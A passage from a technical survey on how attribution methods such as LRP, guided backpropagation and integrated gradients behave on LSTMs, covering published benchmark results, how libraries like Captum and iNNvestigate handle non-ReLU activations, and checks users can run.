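One comparison appears to contradict the good results for LRP. Ancona and colleagues trained a 64-unit LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 87.3% accuracy. They then applied the same measure they had used on handwritten digits, with words in place of pixels. DeepLIFT had closely matched integrated gradients on the digit networks, but it did not on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues describe a 2017 word-deletion test by Ancona and others on an LSTM trained on reviews, in which LRP and DeepLIFT did worse than occlusion and gradient × input.

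Arras and colleagues reject the LSTM results as evidence about LRP, because the test used the ordinary derivative at products, which breaks conservation.

Ancona and colleagues' method is different from LRP with signal-take-all. They hardly dispute this, since they call the 2017 results with signal-take-all interesting. Their objection to signal-take-all is practical, because it needs custom code, while their own method only replaces one slope with another.

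The lack of conservation is probably only part of the problem. The ordinary derivative also passes a score to each gate, and epsilon-LRP can inflate scores or reverse their signs at a sigmoid.

Results for the half-half rule support this suspicion. The rule conserves relevance at products, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but it still failed on subtraction and did no better than chance on film reviews. Like the version Ancona and colleagues tested, it sends relevance through the sigmoids.

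Another possible explanation is that the gates in these networks contributed little to the answer, so any rule that gives them half the credit is wrong. None of these studies tested the two explanations separately, which one could do by keeping the half-half rule and replacing the sigmoid's factor with a bounded one, such as DeepLIFT's. The success of signal-take-all is therefore good evidence for keeping relevance out of the gates of a standard LSTM, but we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the product rule and how much from avoiding sigmoids.

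It is also unclear how far the 2018 test applies to tanh, because Ancona and colleagues report using ReLU in the hidden layers of their text models but do not specify whether it replaced the tanh inside the LSTM.

### LSTMs with hand-set weights

The clearest evidence about tanh comes from the LSTMs whose weights Hao set by hand. He compared five methods: occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all.

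One of the networks reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It stores the unclosed brackets in its memory, and each new one enters through a heavily saturated tanh. All three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero, while LRP highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one. The results differ because the gradient methods multiply by the slope of the tanh, which shrinks far faster under saturation than the factor LRP uses.

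The zeros for integrated gradients are surprising because the method's scores should add up to the change in output. They probably arose because the steep part of the tanh was so narrow that none of the sampled points fell inside it.

Hao also varied the saturation directly in the counter network for the letter-pair task. Each count adds tanh(u) to the memory, so a larger u means more saturation. At u = 8, gradient × input gave only zeros. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed visibly. The three networks classified every string identically, and the amount added per count changed by less than 0.001. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the networks compute slightly different functions. A user who retrained a model could therefore get a different explanation for practically the same behavior.

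Finally, Hao ran a deletion test on both letter-pair networks, the counting one and the one that imitates a state machine. He removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. Any string of letters is a valid input, so deletion doesn't create unnatural inputs. The table shows the average percentage of each string that he had to remove, where lower is better.

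| Method | Counting network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

Integrated gradients performs close to the best possible result on the counting network and close to random on the other, though both networks solve the task perfectly. Only occlusion is clearly better than random on both. Someone explaining a trained LSTM usually doesn't know which kind of solution it has learned, so a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

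### Time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten explanation methods on artificial data. The methods included gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, but not LRP or guided backpropagation. The researchers built 70 datasets in which each example had 50 variables over 50 time steps, with a signal hidden in known places. They report results for networks that classified more than 95% of the examples correctly.

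One test measured how far accuracy fell when the highest-scoring values were replaced with fresh draws from the original noise. On the LSTM, no method did clearly better than a random ranking. Overall, the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable in them. In a flood forecast, a method might pick out the right days without showing whether rain or temperature mattered.

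These failures can't come only from sigmoid gates or tanh. Occlusion, which doesn't rely on assumptions about activation functions, also failed, and the researchers saw similar problems in Transformers and in convolutional networks for time series. They attribute the failures to mixing time and variables in one map, though they consider the exact mechanism an open question. To address this, they score the time steps first, then the variables within only the important steps. This improved the maps but required much more computation.

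Recent work has begun to check more than one property. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) examines an LSTM and a Transformer that predict how long an engine will keep running. It deletes and inserts inputs, and adds slight noise to see whether the map stays the same. It also trains a second LSTM from a different random start and compares the two networks' maps for the same 40 engines. This comparison addresses the problem that Hao found with near-identical networks. However, the study computes integrated gradients with only 24 steps, and Poerner and colleagues thought that more than twice as many might still be too few for an LSTM.

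*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions on 30 randomly chosen sales series and found that, on average, they ranked inputs significantly better than chance. But in the deletion test, the variation between series was about as large as the average effect, so the attributions for any one product could be much worse than average.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that one score per input can't faithfully explain a time-series model's overall behavior, because such scores don't represent how earlier values influence later ones. This objection would apply to any activation function.

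An explanation method that works well on other sequence models may not work well on recurrent ones. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) found integrated gradients consistently faithful on SASRec and BERT4Rec, which predict a user's next choice. Both models are Transformers, so they lack the LSTM's forget gates and the tanh it applies to its memory.

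### Guided backpropagation on recurrent models

Very few studies have tested guided backpropagation directly on recurrent models. None of the LSTM comparisons described so far includes it, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) excluded it on the grounds that it is restricted to convolutional networks.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compares explanation methods on convolutional, LSTM and Transformer classifiers, using three text tasks for which people had marked the important words. Gradient-based methods came first or second on every property tested, for all three architectures. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), which reprints the study, lists separate results for guided backpropagation on the LSTM. But if the code changed the backward pass only at ReLUs and the LSTM classifier had none, the results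 listed for guided backpropagation are actually results for the ordinary gradient.

The question-answering model in *Towards Transparent AI Systems* contains an LSTM too, but the masks affect only the scores for the image. On 1,374 pairs of questions and images, these image maps had a rank correlation of 0.29 with maps of where people looked, compared with 0.17 for occlusion maps and 0.62 between maps from different people. These correlations measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. The researchers had no human maps for the question words and only checked which parts of speech scored highest.

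Guided backpropagation is still used on time series. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to explain diagnoses from heart recordings, and applies it at ReLUs, as its inventors intended.

The LRP results on LSTMs in this section all use the epsilon rule for weighted sums, so they also don't show how deep Taylor decomposition's z-plus rule behaves when its inputs include negative values from tanh units.

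## What does standard software do with a model that has no ReLU?

Most people run these methods from a library rather than write the backward pass themselves, so the result for an LSTM depends on how the library finds the units whose backward rule it should change. Guided backpropagation can run without an error even when the model has no such units.

### Guided backpropagation without ReLU layers

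Captum is an attribution library for PyTorch, where programmers build a network out of modules, objects that usually hold one layer or activation function each. For guided backpropagation, Captum attaches a hook, a small function that changes the backward signal, to every module of the class nn.ReLU, while everything else keeps its ordinary derivative.

If the model has no ReLU module, Captum attaches no hooks and returns the plain gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. It prints the warning "Setting backward hooks on ReLU activations" on every run, before it looks for any ReLUs, so users see the same message for a pure LSTM as for VGG-16. The scores are correct derivatives, with the usual weakness at saturated units, but the label is wrong. A researcher who compared "guided backpropagation" with the plain gradient on this LSTM might take their perfect agreement as support for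 the explanation.

This can also happen with a ReLU network if the programmer calls ReLU as a plain function in the model's code instead of adding a module, because Captum doesn't find such calls. Its developers warn about this in the documentation.

iNNvestigate, a library for Keras models, follows a similar pattern. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, gives code for guided backpropagation built on the library. The special rule applies to layers that contain a ReLU, and the default for all others is the ordinary derivative. Alber remarks that the code already works on arbitrary networks, which is true in the sense that it runs.

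iNNvestigate can check a model before analysing it. According to its documentation, a method can raise an exception for a model it can't analyse, and the user can switch the checks off. The documentation doesn't specify which checks each method runs. Some checks are meant only to produce a warning. In the bug report *NotImplementedError raised every time layers are checked* (2023), the GitHub user juliowissing-iis describes running a preset combination of LRP rules on a model with a non-ReLU activation function. The code issued its warning, but a missing branch then caused an unrelated error that stopped the analysis. The developers had intended the code to continue after the warning and produce a heatmap.

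### Models that are partly ReLU

Many models for video or sensor data feed the output of a convolutional ReLU network into an LSTM. For these models, Captum propagates the signal back through the LSTM with true derivatives and applies the masks only in the convolutional part.

Suppose such a model reads two video frames, and the backpropagated signal reaching the same active ReLU unit is 0.1 for the first frame and −0.9 for the second. Guided backpropagation keeps the positive signal and drops the negative one. After rescaling, the unit adds a bright pattern to the first frame and nothing to the second, although a small change to the second would affect the output nine times as much. A dark frame can therefore mean that its signals were negative, that they passed through saturated units in the LSTM, or that the frame didn't matter.

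If the ReLUs are in the layers that turn the LSTM's output into a prediction, the backward pass reaches their masks before it reaches the LSTM. The masks remove some of the signal's negative parts, so even the scores for the LSTM's own inputs are no longer derivatives.

### Relevance rules

Captum also includes LRP, which uses the epsilon rule by default and is stricter about the layers it accepts. The table compares the two methods.

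| Part of the model | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU module | masks | relevance passes unchanged |
| Tanh module | ordinary slope | relevance passes unchanged |
| Sigmoid module | ordinary slope | error |
| LSTM module | ordinary derivative of the whole layer | error |
| Tanh or sigmoid called as a function | ordinary slope | ordinary slope, no error |

The last row is the dangerous case for LRP. Between modules, the backward signal is the relevance, and a function call multiplies it by the function's slope. This does no harm with ReLU, because an active unit has a slope of 1 and an inactive one has no relevance to lose. But a tanh at z = 3 would pass back only about 1% of the relevance. If the code multiplies a gate of 0.5 by a signal of 0.9, a relevance of 1 would become 0.5 for the signal and 0.9 for the gate, or 1.4 in total. An LSTM written with linear modules and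 function calls would pass Captum's checks, but its scores would not follow from any derivation.

Accepting tanh and rejecting sigmoid makes sense because f(z)/z stays bounded for tanh but not for sigmoid. But GELU, SiLU and leaky ReLU modules also raise the error, although dividing by z is safe for all three, so the list isn't a reliable guide to which functions are safe. The user can avoid the error by choosing a rule for the layer by hand. The error message includes an instruction to make sure that the rule is appropriate, which the software can't check.

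innsight, a package for the R language, accepts more. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, cover gradient methods, LRP and DeepLIFT. The package documentation, BIPS's *detailed overview*, lists sigmoid, tanh and softplus among the available activation functions, and the developers' own test file, *test LRP*, applies LRP to a network that combines all three with ReLU. Nothing therefore stops a user from running LRP's simple rule (the epsilon rule with ε = 0) through a sigmoid, where it can reverse the sign of a score.

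For deep Taylor decomposition, Alber's code implements the z-plus rule by setting negative weights to zero and leaving the inputs as they are, so negative tanh outputs can lead to very large scores of opposite signs. Alber restricts the formula to layers with positive inputs and outputs, and iNNvestigate's documentation gives the same condition for its fast z-plus rule, but the example code doesn't check for it. In January 2024, a user reported on iNNvestigate's *Issues* page that the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 had produced negative scores on a ResNet. The rule shouldn't produce negative scores when the inputs and the explained output are all positive, so a negative score is a warning sign that is easy to check for.

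Other failures are easier to see, because nobody would mistake a blank map for an explanation. The user mattfedrau reported in *Custom keras layer no relevances* (2023) that deep Taylor decomposition returned zeros everywhere for a model with a custom layer. The user couldn't tell whether the library lacked support for the layer or the code contained a mistake.

Zennit is another PyTorch library for LRP and related methods. According to its *Getting started* page, it works only on models built strictly from modules, including their activation functions, because it overwrites the modules' gradients. Koenen and Wright note that SHAP handles both Keras and PyTorch models and implements many methods based on Shapley values. The methods that only run the network on altered inputs need no rules for activation functions.

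### Why a fused LSTM hides its units

PyTorch's standard LSTM is a single module. It passes the whole sequence to one compiled operation, which computes all the gates, signals and memory states and returns the outputs. The sigmoids and tanhs inside are not modules, so a library cannot attach hooks to them. The library can change the signal that enters the LSTM from above or leaves it at the bottom, but not what happens inside.

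To use LRP rules, the user has to write the LSTM out step by step, copy in the trained weights and confirm that the predictions stay the same. The approach that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used for Mamba then works without a special library. The user treats every gate as a constant in the backward pass and rewrites each tanh(z) as z times the constant tanh(z)/z. Neither change affects the predictions. Gradient × input then gives the same scores as LRP with the epsilon rule (ε = 0) and signal-take-all.

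### Two published applications

*XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2020) uses LRP to explain predictions about business processes. Its network reads the activities so far in a case, such as a loan application, and predicts the next activity. Its LSTM layer reads the sequence in both directions and applies tanh at the cell output. When the network predicts that the bank will decline an application, an analyst would want to know which earlier activity led to that prediction.

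They followed the 2017 method of Arras and colleagues, which assigns all the relevance to the signals and none to the gates. They define rules only for weighted sums and products, so relevance presumably passes through tanh unchanged. These rules would give no relevance to an activity that matters only because it opens a gate, but that is not evidence that their heatmaps are wrong.

*Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (Tuckey, Broda and Russo, 2019) applies LRP to a harder case, a network that summarises news articles. One LSTM reads the article in both directions and a second writes the summary, using an attention mechanism that reweights the article's words for each word of the summary. The paper assigns no relevance to the gates, extends the same rule to the products in the attention mechanism, and describes no separate rule for tanh.

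Tuckey and colleagues made one map for each of the first 50 words of a summary, and the 50 maps were almost identical. For example, the map for "the" hardly differed from the map for "investigation", which came 23 words later in the summary. Neither map highlighted "video" in the article, although the summary was largely about a video. But the attention weights changed drastically from word to word. Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the second LSTM gets most of its information directly from the first and that attention has little effect. If so, the similar maps could be accurate.

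To test the maps, they averaged the absolute scores over all 50 maps and deleted the highest-scoring words from the article. For some articles, the summary quickly got much worse, while deleting the lowest-scoring words did much less damage. For others, there was no clear difference between the two deletions. They could not tell the good maps from the bad ones by looking at them. Because they averaged the maps first, the test also can't show whether the map for any single word was right.

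### Checks a user can run

The quickest check is to list the layers whose rule the library changed. Captum's guided backpropagation object stores its hooks in the list `backward_hooks`, and if this is empty after a run, the map is the plain gradient. For LRP, Captum's `verbose` option prints the rules as they are applied. iNNvestigate can print details of the backward pass, including the smallest and largest values at each stage, which would reveal scores that become very large at a sigmoid. None of these lists includes operations that the programmer called as functions, so someone also has to read the model's code.

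Comparing the guided backpropagation map with the plain gradient shows whether the library has returned the plain gradient without warning, even if its code can't be inspected. Both maps must explain the same output, such as the class score before the final conversion to probabilities. If they match on many inputs, the guided rule is having no effect. One match isn't enough, because the rule also changes nothing when no negative signal reaches an active ReLU. A difference shows only that the library changed the signal somewhere, and one ReLU near the output can be enough to cause it.

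For the tiny network y = −3·tanh(−2x) at x = 1, guided backpropagation in Captum returns the true derivative, 0.424. Software that applied either of the method's masks to tanh would return 0.

Conservation can only be used to check LRP, since guided backpropagation has no total to conserve. Captum can return the difference between the output and the sum of the scores. Its documentation describes the scores as adding up to 1, but the code multiplies them by the output before returning them. If someone had called tanh as a function and it was saturated, most of the relevance would vanish there and the difference would be large. A large difference can also come from biases or from ε, in which case it is harmless.

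A difference of zero is weak evidence, because an implementation can force it. Suppose a unit has a bias of 1 and two inputs that contribute 1 and 0, so z = 2. If the unit's relevance is 1, the epsilon rule with a very small ε gives 0.5 to the first input, 0 to the second and 0.5 to the bias. The formula that Tuckey and colleagues used spreads the bias's share evenly over the inputs, and the formula in *XNAP* has a setting that does the same. The inputs' scores then become 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1, but the second input gets 0.25 despite contributing 0.

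Randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on what the network learned. Of the modified backward passes that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT succeeded. The plain gradient also passes this check, so the check can't detect a guided map that is just the plain gradient. It doesn't detect reversed signs or saturation either. On an LSTM, the map may change simply because fresh random weights are usually small, which leaves the gates near 0.5 and the tanh units unsaturated. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix keeps their sizes and makes the comparison fairer.

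The most informative check is a toy task with a known answer, run with the same kind of layers and the same software as the real model. A subtraction task exposes wrong signs and bad product rules. Because subtraction favours signal-take-all, a second task should make the decision depend on a gate, as in the moneybag game. Even a method that passes both may fail on the real network, which can use its gates in ways that neither toy network does.
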